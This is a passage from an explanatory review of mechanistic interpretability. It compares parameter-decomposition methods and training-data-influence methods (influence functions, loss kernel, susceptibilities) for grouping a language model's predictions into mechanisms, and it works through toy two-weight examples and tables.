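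These themes are encouraging, but they do not establish that the samples use the same weights. Michaud and colleagues had a better test in their toy network with 500 parity subtasks, where they knew which samples belonged together. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar, on average, than gradients from different subtasks. However, the cluster sizes did not match the subtask frequencies, which followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4, while the cluster sizes gave about −1.1. For the language model, the cluster sizes gave −1.24, and the quantization hypothesis predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this rough agreement is weak support for the hypothesis.

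They also excluded samples that the model could have predicted by continuing a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. They did this because such samples are very common and because the algorithm had trouble grouping them in early experiments. That trouble is worrying, because induction is among the best-understood mechanisms in language models and is the kind the algorithm should find.

### Two weights and four samples

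A model with two weights is enough to show why gradients can be misleading. The model computes f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are both currently 1. Its loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the right answer. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is ((f − y)x₁, (f − y)x₂), which is the error multiplied by each input.

| Sample | Input (x₁, x₂) | Output f | Right answer y | Weights used | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
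| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.1 | a | (−0.1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.1 | b | (0, −0.1) |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.1 | a and b | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| D | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.9 | a | (0.2, 0) |

Sample C has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both A and B, but A and B have a similarity of 0, so similarity is not transitive. Using the same single mechanism is transitive, because if A and B each used the same one as C, they would also match each other. A clustering algorithm that puts each sample in one group has to separate C from A, separate C from B, or put all three together. Each option misdescribes the model, because C is polygenic and belongs with both A and B.

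Samples A and D both use only weight a, but their gradients have a cosine similarity of −1. The model's answer is too low on A and too high on D, so a should rise for A and fall for D. A gradient depends on both the weights that produced a prediction and the change that would improve it. On the angular scale, D has a similarity of 0 with A and 0.5 with B, so the algorithm would treat D as closer to B, even though D and B use no weights in common.

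A weight can have a large gradient even when it contributes nothing to the output. If b were 0, for example, the gradient on sample B would still be (0, −1.1).

Selecting confident, correct predictions partly addresses this second problem. Michaud and colleagues point out that they could not sort samples by the model's mechanism if the model had no mechanism for predicting them. Their selection excludes most cases like the one in which b is 0. Language models also have a different loss function, which always falls as the probability of the right token rises, so the overshoot on sample D cannot happen and every gradient pushes the probability of the right token up.

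But the gradient still depends on which token is right. Two predictions could use the same mechanism to produce different words, and their gradients could differ because the desired outputs do. This may help explain why most clusters contained a single predicted token and why induction was hard to group. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, and step 2 then scales up whatever small differences remain. If the right answer on sample A had a probability of exactly 1, the sample's gradient would be (0, 0), which has no direction, although the model would still be using *a*.

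The selection helps less with samples like C. Michaud and colleagues hoped that predictions with very low loss would more often be monogenic, but they call the assumption that each token involves only one quantum "likely unrealistic". They also describe the algorithm as neither very principled nor scalable.

### Dividing the weights into parts

In the toy model, the weights (1, 1) can be split into two parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and samples grouped by the parts they need. A and D need (1, 0), B needs (0, 1), and C needs both. C can therefore belong to both groups, and the grouping doesn't depend on whether the model's answer was too high or too low.

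For a real network, researchers have to find the parts. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe one method, local loss landscape decomposition, that still starts with gradients. It learns a set of directions in weight space and reconstructs each sample's gradient from only a few of them, so one sample can involve several directions. The other methods reconstruct the weights themselves.

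The earliest of these, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the weights of a network as one vector and look for *parameter components*, vectors of the same length that add up to it. They consider the weights the natural place to look for mechanisms because training stores everything a network learns there. A component can include weights from many neurons, heads and layers. For example, if a network has learned that the sky is blue, they contend that a single vector of weights implements this fact, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

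There are countless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues add two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Treating every neuron as a component would describe the network accurately, but the description would be needlessly long, and a single neuron often takes part in unrelated computations. Together with the requirement that the components sum to the vector, these two follow the principle that the best description is the shortest adequate one.

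To find such components, they start with arbitrary vectors and improve them by repeating four steps:

1. Adjust the components so that their sum comes closer to the network's weights.
2. On each input, use gradients of the *output* to estimate how much each component contributes. In the toy model, the gradient of the output is (1, 0) for sample A and (2, 0) for sample D, which point the same way.
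3. Keep only the components with the highest estimates, run the network with these alone, and adjust them so that the output comes closer to the original. In some cases the intermediate activations must match too, because different computations can produce the same output.
4. Penalise components that involve more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than they need.

Braun and colleagues tested this method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered the mechanisms with only small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and another computed functions that spanned several layers, so treating each neuron or layer as one mechanism would fail in these cases. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, which rules the method out for language models of any size.

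### Smaller parts and random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later in 2025, saves memory by using smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of *subcomponents*, each of which is the product of two vectors:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector U and a row vector V. Given an input x, it multiplies V by x to get a single number, then outputs U scaled by that number. It therefore responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the outgoing ones. The weight matrix W can be split into a sum of more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that overlap in the same neurons. Subcomponents from one or more matrices can then be combined into a full component.

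The method also replaces the gradient estimates. An additional neural network learns to predict a *causal importance* for every subcomponent on every sample, a score *g* between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not affect the output. A score of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. To train these scores, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

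m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, then *m* is always 1 and the subcomponent stays at full strength. If *g* is 0, *m* can be anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay close to the original whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the scores as low as this allows.

Christensen and Smith applied the method to a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, which they had trained to do induction. The decomposition recovered the two expected steps with only 16 subcomponents. Eleven of these were in the matrix that carries the identity of the repeated token, which could be any of 128 tokens. The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost exactly, but its attention pattern in one layer differed noticeably, so a close match in outputs does not guarantee a close match in internal activations.

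Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active subcomponents across both. A few in the first MLP block were active only on one athlete's name, and suppressing these made the model much less likely to name his sport while barely affecting the other sentence. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the suppressed weights seem to be needed only for recalling the sport from the athlete. Two sentences are very little evidence. Christensen and Smith note that when a decomposition covers a small part of a model, training can add new computation to the unused subcomponents, so they changed the training to prevent this. They also cite earlier evidence that researchers can edit a fact at a place where the network does not store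 it.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Adversarial parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keeps the subcomponents and the causal importance scores but tests them more severely. It has four requirements:

- **Parameter-faithful:** The parts add up to the network's weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small and treats it as unneeded on every input. (This is different from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns performance.)
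- **Minimal:** As few parts as possible are causally important on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** Any set of parts that includes all the important ones is enough to produce the original output.
- **Simple:** Each part involves as little computation as possible. Without this requirement, the whole network could count as one part.

The third requirement is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose one part raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would allow both to count as unneeded. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so both are important under the stricter rule.

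The rule also excludes parts that have nothing to do with how the network works. In the two-weight model, one could write

(1, 1) = (1, 7) + (7, 1) + (−7, −7)

and claim that sample A needs only (1, 7) and sample B only (7, 1). The parts add up correctly, and each sample gets its original output of 1 from the single part that it supposedly needs. But if (1, 7) and (7, 1) are both present on sample A, the output is 8. With the sensible parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding any amount of the unneeded part leaves the output at 1. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme version in which every training example has its own invented part. This would amount to a lookup table, and one could construct it without examining the network's weights at all, apart from a leftover part to make the sum come out right.

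If parts can be removed in any combination, explanations of different samples can also be combined. If one set of parts explains sample A and another explains sample B, the union of the two sets should still give the right output on both. Without this property, saying that two samples share a part would mean little, because the part might work on each only when the other sample's parts were absent. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same requirement to prevent feature splitting, in which several narrow parts replace one broad part.

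Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts. Random removal tests typical combinations and can miss rare ones that do great damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with only random removal, they could find permitted combinations that made the reconstruction worse than chance. They therefore added a search for harmful combinations, which adjusts the strengths of the unneeded parts in the direction that increases the error, while training adjusts the parts to withstand these changes.

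An unlimited search would be too strict. A network that packs many mechanisms into few neurons has small amounts of interference from the mechanisms it is not using, and these mostly cancel out. A search that could remove all the negative interference and keep all the positive would change the output even if the decomposition were good. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search reuse its choices across many inputs, so that it finds systematic faults and cannot exploit the noise on a single input.

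Rank-one parts are not enough to meet the fourth requirement, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to one rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty that is larger for one part used on half of all inputs than for two parts used on a quarter each. They do not claim that this is the best measure of simplicity.

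### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) had some causal importance at any one position in the text.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones are present:

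| Parts present | Loss | Training compute after which the original model did equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the parts that count as important on each input, the loss is 2.94 rather than 2.71. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so these parts miss much of what it learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately did not train for good performance with only these parts, because a decomposition could easily achieve it without reflecting how the model works, as the lookup table does.

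The decomposition also meets the third requirement only partly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, was used to measure how far the model's predictions moved during a search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded parts. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some of these combinations change the output drastically.

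The individual subcomponents were nevertheless quite specialised. Some responded to newlines, some to conjunctions such as "and" or "but", and some to words about time. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single subcomponent that responded to the start of an emoticon so that the model would complete the emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they acknowledge picking a favourable case.

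### Attention computations that span several heads

The attention layers show most clearly how this grouping changes what counts as one mechanism. How strongly a head attends to an earlier position depends on how well a *query* computed at the current position matches a *key* computed at the earlier one. The model's second layer has six heads, and no query or key subcomponent lies entirely within one of them. That alone is weak evidence that mechanisms span heads, because a subcomponent's weights in a head may have no effect there, so Bushnaq and colleagues traced several computations.

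One example is attention to the previous token. One head in the layer places about 60% of its attention there, so by the usual standard it is the "previous token head". But one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent jointly produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. The heads also appear to read mostly different information from those tokens, although the evidence for this is weaker. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would probably divide this computation into several mechanisms.

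In the same head, the query subcomponent for recent tokens also interacts with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. So one head can contain parts of two different computations, and one subcomponent can contribute to both.

In a third case, a subcomponent responds to inputs where the prediction does not depend on it. One query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually causally important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". The query affects attention only if it matches a key, and the keys that match it respond to such words. After "he" or "they", removing the subcomponent typically does not change the prediction. The standard of shared parameters therefore does not group "he is" with "there is", even though the same weights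 respond to both.

### Whether two sentences share a mechanism

Causal importance can be specific to one prediction, so it can be used to compare two samples directly. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that matter when the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". Using the search for harmful combinations, they found 150 subcomponents for the princess prompt and 160 for the prince prompt, with 95 in common at the same positions. The shared subcomponents include a pathway that responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun, but the pathway that carries the information that a princess is female is absent for the prince prompt.

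Without that search, they could reduce each explanation to six subcomponents. The six for the princess give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. The two sets of six have no members in common. A lenient test would therefore suggest that the two sentences use entirely different parts of the network, while a strict test shows extensive overlap. The six are also far from a complete account, since the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 when harmful combinations of the other parts are present. Under the same test, the larger set gives "her" a probability of 0.443, which is much higher but still below the original model's.

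This kind of overlap varies in degree, and some of it is uninformative. The query and key subcomponents for recent tokens are causally important on 97% and almost 100% of tokens, so under a literal reading of the standard, almost all samples share a mechanism. Another subcomponent in the last layer is essential to predicting a closing bracket, but probably only because it sets the general size of the activations. To group samples usefully, a researcher has to discount such generic subcomponents or look at which combinations of subcomponents recur.

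### What the decomposition leaves undecided

The method finds subcomponents, and a mechanism may consist of several. Bushnaq and colleagues have a rule for merging subcomponents that tend to be important together, but they did not tune it carefully and rarely used the results. The rule also applies only to subcomponents that are important at the same position in the text. An induction head is a standard example of one mechanism, but the rule could fail to merge its parts, because its queries and keys operate at different positions and may never meet that condition.

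They also do not know how much resistance to harmful combinations a good decomposition should have. They suggest requiring enough for the removals that researchers will realistically want to make when they study or edit the model. This is sensible, but whether a part counts as needed can then depend on what somebody plans to do with the network.

Dividing a network into mechanisms assumes that it has separate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it could not be divided into functional units. They consider parts that met all their requirements to be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add that outside toy networks one must first "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist". The researchers could check their method against known mechanisms in the toy networks,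 but the 67-million-parameter model has no known answer to check against. If a decomposition of that model only partly meets the requirements, the method may need improvement, or the model may not divide cleanly into parts.

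## Grouping by shared data

A network learns everything it does from its training data, even if it doesn't divide cleanly into parts. The shared-data standard therefore groups two samples under one mechanism if the network learned to predict both from the same training examples. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they ask whether a change in the training data would affect both predictions in the same way.

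Samples can be grouped by the training data they depend on without first deciding what the network's parts are. One could retrain the network many times on different selections of data, record only its loss on each sample, and group the samples whose losses move together. Researchers who disagree about whether the right unit is a head, an edge or a rank-one matrix would get the same groups. But language models train on billions of tokens, so retraining without each example in turn is infeasible. Most methods therefore estimate the effects from the weights of the trained network, which raises some of the questions about parts again.

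### Skills defined by their training data

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) used small-scale retraining to study which mixtures of data train a language model fastest. It defined a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of data, where training on part of the set lowers the loss on the rest. This definition alone excludes very little, since a random half of a corpus would usually qualify.

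Their second definition is more demanding. It draws an arrow from skill *i* to skill *j* if a model needs no more data to learn *j* from an even mixture of the two than from *j*'s data alone. A collection is an *ordered skill set* if it has some but not all of the possible arrows. A random division of a corpus has every arrow, because any group helps with any other. Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, came close to this when sorted by type of instruction, with 97.4% of the possible arrows. Legal texts sorted by source had only 3.9%, and task categories in the Natural Instructions dataset had 42.7%.

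Some of the arrows represent substantial help. One model trained on equal parts of four tasks: question generation and question answering, each in Spanish and English. After the same number of steps, its loss on Spanish question generation was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task, even though it had seen a quarter as much Spanish question generation data.

However, an arrow means that one kind of data helps with another, not that the network computes one result from the other. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half its data concerned the tens digit, which has no bearing on the ones digit. In LEGO, a synthetic puzzle, each letter stands for 0 or 1, and each clause defines a letter as the same as another or its opposite. Working out the fourth letter in a chain requires the third, yet adding data about the third did little to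 reduce the loss on the fourth.

Chen and colleagues also used the puzzle to test whether they could recover known skills without labels. They trained a model ten times, each time on a different random mixture of five skills, and measured the loss on 500 test samples at 120 points in each run. Clustering the samples by their 1,200 losses assigned 61.0% of them to the right skill. They also clustered the samples by embeddings, the lists of activations a model uses to represent a text, and the best embeddings assigned 38.4% correctly. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

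The result supports the data standard, but 61% is far from reliable. The five skills also differ in difficulty, so samples may have had similar losses because they were about equally hard. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found a related weakness in arithmetic, where clustering plain loss curves missed the skill of carrying, but a finer analysis of the curves recovered it.

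### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining without doing any. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Suppose training has reached the weights with the lowest average loss, and someone gives one training example *j* a little extra weight, ε, in that average. Let g_j be the gradient of the loss on example *j*, and let H be the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The effect on another sample *i* follows in three steps:

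1. At the lowest point, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds a gradient of εg_j, so the weights begin to move.
2. After a small move Δ, the gradient of the original average loss is HΔ. The weights settle where the two cancel, HΔ + εg_j = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g_j.
3. The loss on sample *i* changes by its own gradient times the move, which is −ε(g_i · H⁻¹ · g_j).

If g_i · H⁻¹ · g_j is positive, giving example *j* more weight in training lowers the loss on example *i*. Removing *j* from a training set of *n* examples corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so it raises the loss on *i* by (g_i · H⁻¹ · g_j)/*n*.

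Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. If a move in some direction would harm many of them, H is large in that direction and the weights hardly move. When they left H⁻¹ out of the estimates for a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a given test image of a 7, but many were harmful. In a similar classifier for all ten digits, estimates that included H⁻¹ closely matched what happened when they removed each of the 500 most influential images and retrained.

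The derivation is less reliable for neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that training rarely reaches a true minimum and that H often has zero or negative curvature in some directions. The usual fixes make H invertible but change what the formula estimates. Even an exact answer could mislead, because removing one example may have no effect while similar examples remain, and two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

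### The link to gradient similarity

The formula gives the influence of one sample on another, while the standard is whether the same training examples matter to both. The two are nearly equivalent. Multiplying each training example *k*'s influence on sample *i* by its influence on sample *j* and averaging the products gives g_i · H⁻¹GH⁻¹ · g_j, where G is the average of g_k g_kᵀ over the training data. For a model that predicts probabilities and fits its data well, G is approximately equal to H, so the average is approximately g_i · H⁻¹ · g_j.

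Dividing by the size of each sample's influence on itself gives a similarity between −1 and 1:

S(i, j) = (g_i · H⁻¹ · g_j) / √[(g_i · H⁻¹ · g_i)(g_j · H⁻¹ · g_j)]

Replacing H with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, turns this into the cosine similarity of the gradients, which Michaud and colleagues used for clustering in their search for quanta. Near a trained solution, comparing gradients therefore differs from comparing influence only in the *metric*, which sets how much a difference in each direction counts.

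Samples A and D in the two-weight model from the discussion of shared parameters have a similarity of −1. Although misleading as a measure of shared weights, this value is correct as a measure of shared data, because any training example that improves one of the two predictions makes the other worse.

The metric can also change the groups. For this model, H depends only on the training inputs. If the input (1, 0) was a hundred times as common in training as (0, 1), H is proportional to diag(100, 1), and the overall scale cancels out of the similarity.

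| Pair | Weights that both use | Similarity with H = identity | Similarity with H = diag(100, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | none | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | *a* | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| B and C | *b* | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| A and D | *a* | −1 | −1 |

Sample C was equally similar to A and B under the first metric, but under the second it clearly belongs with B. A hundred times as many examples constrain *a* as constrain *b*, so counting C more heavily in training moves *b* a hundred times as far as *a*, and nearly all the benefit goes to B. The model still computes C's output as 1 + 1, with each weight contributing half. If (0, 1) had been the common input, C would belong with A, although the weights and the computation would be the same. The data standard therefore depends on how common each input was in training, which the trained network's computation on C does not show.

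### Checking influence against retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples contain what the network learned from them. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, and kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For each case, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the right version than a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".

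The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the removed pattern reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a plain keyword search found every time. For facts it was at most 35%. Replacing H with the identity consistently gave the weakest results of the three approximations compared, so the choice of metric also matters in practice.

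Many of the other influential sentences were less directly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive but could still help a model match "himself" to "boy". For facts, the relevance is more doubtful. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. "Buenos Aires, October 23." could count as evidence about which country has Buenos Aires as its capital. Sindlinger and colleagues did not cluster their test cases, but clustering them by shared influences might group two unrelated facts about Buenos Aires merely because both mention the city.

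### Losses that rise and fall together

Inverting H is impractical for a large network. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) avoids this by making many small random changes to the weights, strongly favouring changes that keep the average loss low. It then measures the covariance between the losses on two samples across these changes, which is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together. This covariance also estimates how much weighting one sample more heavily would lower the expected loss on the other.

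If the average loss is shaped like a smooth bowl around the trained weights, the covariance is approximately proportional to g_i · (H + λI)⁻¹ · g_j. The λI term, where I is the identity matrix, comes from keeping the altered weights close to the originals. If the weights were changed at random with no preference for low loss, only this term would remain, and the covariance would be proportional to plain gradient similarity, g_i · g_j.

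Adam and colleagues proved that the covariance is zero if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights. They tested the method on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a different set of input symbols for each. The 10,000 samples formed one large cluster for each operation, and covariances between the operations were close to zero. A third, smaller cluster contained divisions of zero, which can be answered without dividing because the result is always zero. The grouping is sensible, but the separate symbols made the operations easy to tell apart. Nobody had established how this network performs the two operations, so the near-zero covariances do not prove that it uses separate weights for them.

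### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used a related method to group ordinary text. Spectroscopists shine light on a material and infer its structure from how it responds. Gordon and colleagues instead consider a slight change to the training data, in which one token *y* in its context *x* gets a little more weight, and they measure how each component of the network responds. They call this response the *susceptibility* of component C:

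χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here L is the average loss, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only C's weights vary. The covariance comes from random changes to the weights, as in the loss kernel, so no retraining is needed. A negative susceptibility means, roughly, that disturbing C harms the prediction of this token more than it harms predictions in general. In Pythia-14M, each token has 32 susceptibilities, one for each component.

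Their explanation of why these lists should form clusters begins with patterns in language. The true probabilities of every next token in every context can be arranged in a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks this table into *modes*, each of which links a pattern of contexts to a pattern of continuations. Their toy example has three contexts that end in a full stop. One always continues with a capitalised word, another always continues with a new line, and the third can do either. The table has two modes, an average of the two continuations and a contrast between them. The ambiguous context does not contribute to the contrast.

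Each token in context has a *propensity* for each pair of modes, a number for how far that pair accounts for the token's presence. Gordon and colleagues show that the token's list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

The weights s_αβ(xy) are the propensities, χ_αβ is the network's response to each pair of modes, and χ̄ is the same for every token. The propensities depend only on the language. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar propensities, so the network's responses to them must also be similar.

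The converse does not hold. The network may respond the same way to different tokens because it has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them. A list of 32 numbers also cannot preserve every difference between thousands of modes, so two learned patterns that affect the same components could look alike. Nobody knows the true probabilities in the table, so researchers cannot check the explanation directly.

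Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal opinions and emails, and found 510 clusters. The clusters contain 976 tokens on average, so they cover at most about 64% of the sample. Of 30 clusters chosen at random, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their tokens. Some uses of the same token are in different clusters. For example, asterisks for multiplication are separate from asterisks that mark italics, and brackets that open a function's arguments are separate from those that open a list item such as "(a)". Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

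They also repeated the analysis with random changes that had no preference for low loss, which is comparable to replacing H with the identity. This produced 288 clusters, which were smaller on average and had less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore affects the grouping, but there is no agreed measure of which set of clusters is better.

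### The half that match autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features found by *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to recognisable patterns in text. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so the team used autoencoders for the larger Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

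They took up to 30 examples from each cluster and looked for a feature that was unusually active on the token in question. A feature matched if, in at least 80% of the examples, its activation on that token was in the top 10% for the surrounding text. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features reached the top 10% in under 5% of examples from other clusters, so most were not active everywhere.

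The lack of a match for the other 251 clusters is hard to interpret. The larger model may represent the pattern differently, or divide it among several features that each fall short of 80%. The matching feature could be in a layer outside the comparison, or the autoencoder may have missed it. Several features are usually active on any token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster, so there was no reason to expect a one-to-one correspondence. Some clusters may also not correspond to any unit in the network. Because the missing matches are consistent with all of these explanations, they are not evidence that the clusters are spurious or that susceptibilities reveal mechanisms that autoencoders miss.

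Even a match does not show that a feature helps predict the tokens in a cluster. The comparison measures features at the token's own position, after the model has processed the token, whereas the token's susceptibility concerns its prediction from the text before it. A feature that responds to opening brackets would match a cluster of predicted opening brackets even if it played no part in predicting them. It could also match several bracket clusters and still pass the check against other clusters, because that check used only 20 clusters chosen at random. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate and claim only that the two methods are consistent.

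### Shared data without shared machinery

One objection to the data standard is that things can occur together in training data without the network handling them together. If all the Latin phrases in a corpus were in legal documents, removing those documents would harm predictions of both Latin and case citations, regardless of which parts of the network produced each. Defenders can reply that the unit of data should be a single prediction, not a document. The proof by Adam and colleagues supports this reply, because predictions that depend on separate weights have zero covariance even when they occur in the same document.

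The reply works only if no training example links the two sets of weights. In the two-weight model, suppose the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) were equally common. H is then proportional to a matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and samples A and B have a similarity of −0.5, although they share no weights. Counting A more heavily in the training loss raises *a*, so *b* must fall to keep the answers to (1, 1) about right, and the model's answer to B, which was already too low, gets worse. Such linking examples are probably very common in language, since most predictions are polygenic. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to expect separate weights for separate mechanisms in a deep network.

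The opposite objection is that very different data can teach a network the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text and found that it still learned the construction from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar with facts. A model trained on all of Wikipedia learned about 660 of the facts they tested, and a model trained without the supporting sentences still got roughly 400 of these right. It may have got some of them right only because the filter missed a sentence or the answer was easy to guess.

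This is a serious problem if "the same data" means the same sentences. Defenders of influence functions have a good answer. They count examples as shared when those examples would move the weights in ways that help both predictions. If a network learned to copy from computer code and used the same weights to copy names in novels, the code would influence its predictions about the novels. But this answer relies on gradients with respect to the weights, so the standard now depends on how the network stores what it learned.

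Influence functions also do not measure what happened during training. An example that the network now predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero and therefore no influence, even if it was essential early in training. Repeating the analysis on copies of the network saved during training would help, and Adam and colleagues suggest doing so with the loss kernel. Other methods trace an example's effect through training, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that these are hard to apply to many predictions at once.

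Gordon and colleagues defend the data standard on different grounds. They think it natural that networks develop internal structure in response to patterns in their training data, so finding the patterns a network responds to should help locate that structure. They report that tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster tend to have similar susceptibilities in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the clusters are not accidents of one small network, but we would also expect it if the clusters described English and computer code more than the mechanisms of any particular model. A large network could respond to a pattern with two mechanisms where a small one uses one. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the two uses of an opening bracket involve different mechanisms because their susceptibilities differ. A more direct test would be to ablate the components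 that respond most to one use and check whether the network still handles the other.

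## Whether skills are separate, nested, overlapping or composed

Clustering usually puts each sample in at most one group, as Michaud and colleagues did with gradients in 2023 and Gordon and colleagues did with susceptibilities. This suits a network in which every prediction depends on a single skill. But skills can also be nested, overlapping or composed, and each of these relations needs a different mathematical object.

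Three-digit addition can illustrate all four relations between skills. Given 457 + 268, a small transformer outputs 0725, one digit at a time from the left. Each output digit is a token and therefore a separate sample. In the ones column, 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves a 5 and carries a 1. The tens column is then 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, which leaves a 2 and carries another 1. The hundreds column is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, with nothing to carry.

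| Relation between skills | Mathematical object | Example in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | A partition: every sample belongs to exactly one group | Each output digit is in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands position |
| Nested | A tree: two groups are either disjoint or one contains the other | Some carries happen only because an earlier carry pushed the column up to 10, and these form a group within all carries |
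| Overlapping | A cover: a sample can belong to several groups | The 2 in 0725 needs both the addition of the tens column and a carry |
| Composed | A directed graph: an arrow from A to B means that B uses A's output | The tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column |

The first three objects describe which samples belong together. The graph also shows which skills use the output of others. If skill B always uses the output of skill A, then every sample that needs B also needs A, so the samples for B form a group inside the samples for A. A researcher looking only at the samples could not tell this from ordinary nesting.

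### When the method and the structure do not match

Suppose a researcher uses a clustering algorithm to sort addition samples into four groups, and the groups match the four digit positions. These groups are correct, but they don't show carrying as a separate skill. If the digits are random, a carry reaches the tens column 45% of the time and the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, so those two groups are roughly even mixtures of samples that need a carry and samples that don't.

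Using more groups only partly helps. Seven groups could separate the thousands, hundreds and tens digits each into those that receive a carry and those that don't, with the ones digits in the seventh group. Each group would then be uniform, but the skill of carrying would be split across three groups that the algorithm treats as unrelated. The problem grows quickly with the number of skills, since ten skills that can occur in any combination could require 1,024 groups, most with very few samples.

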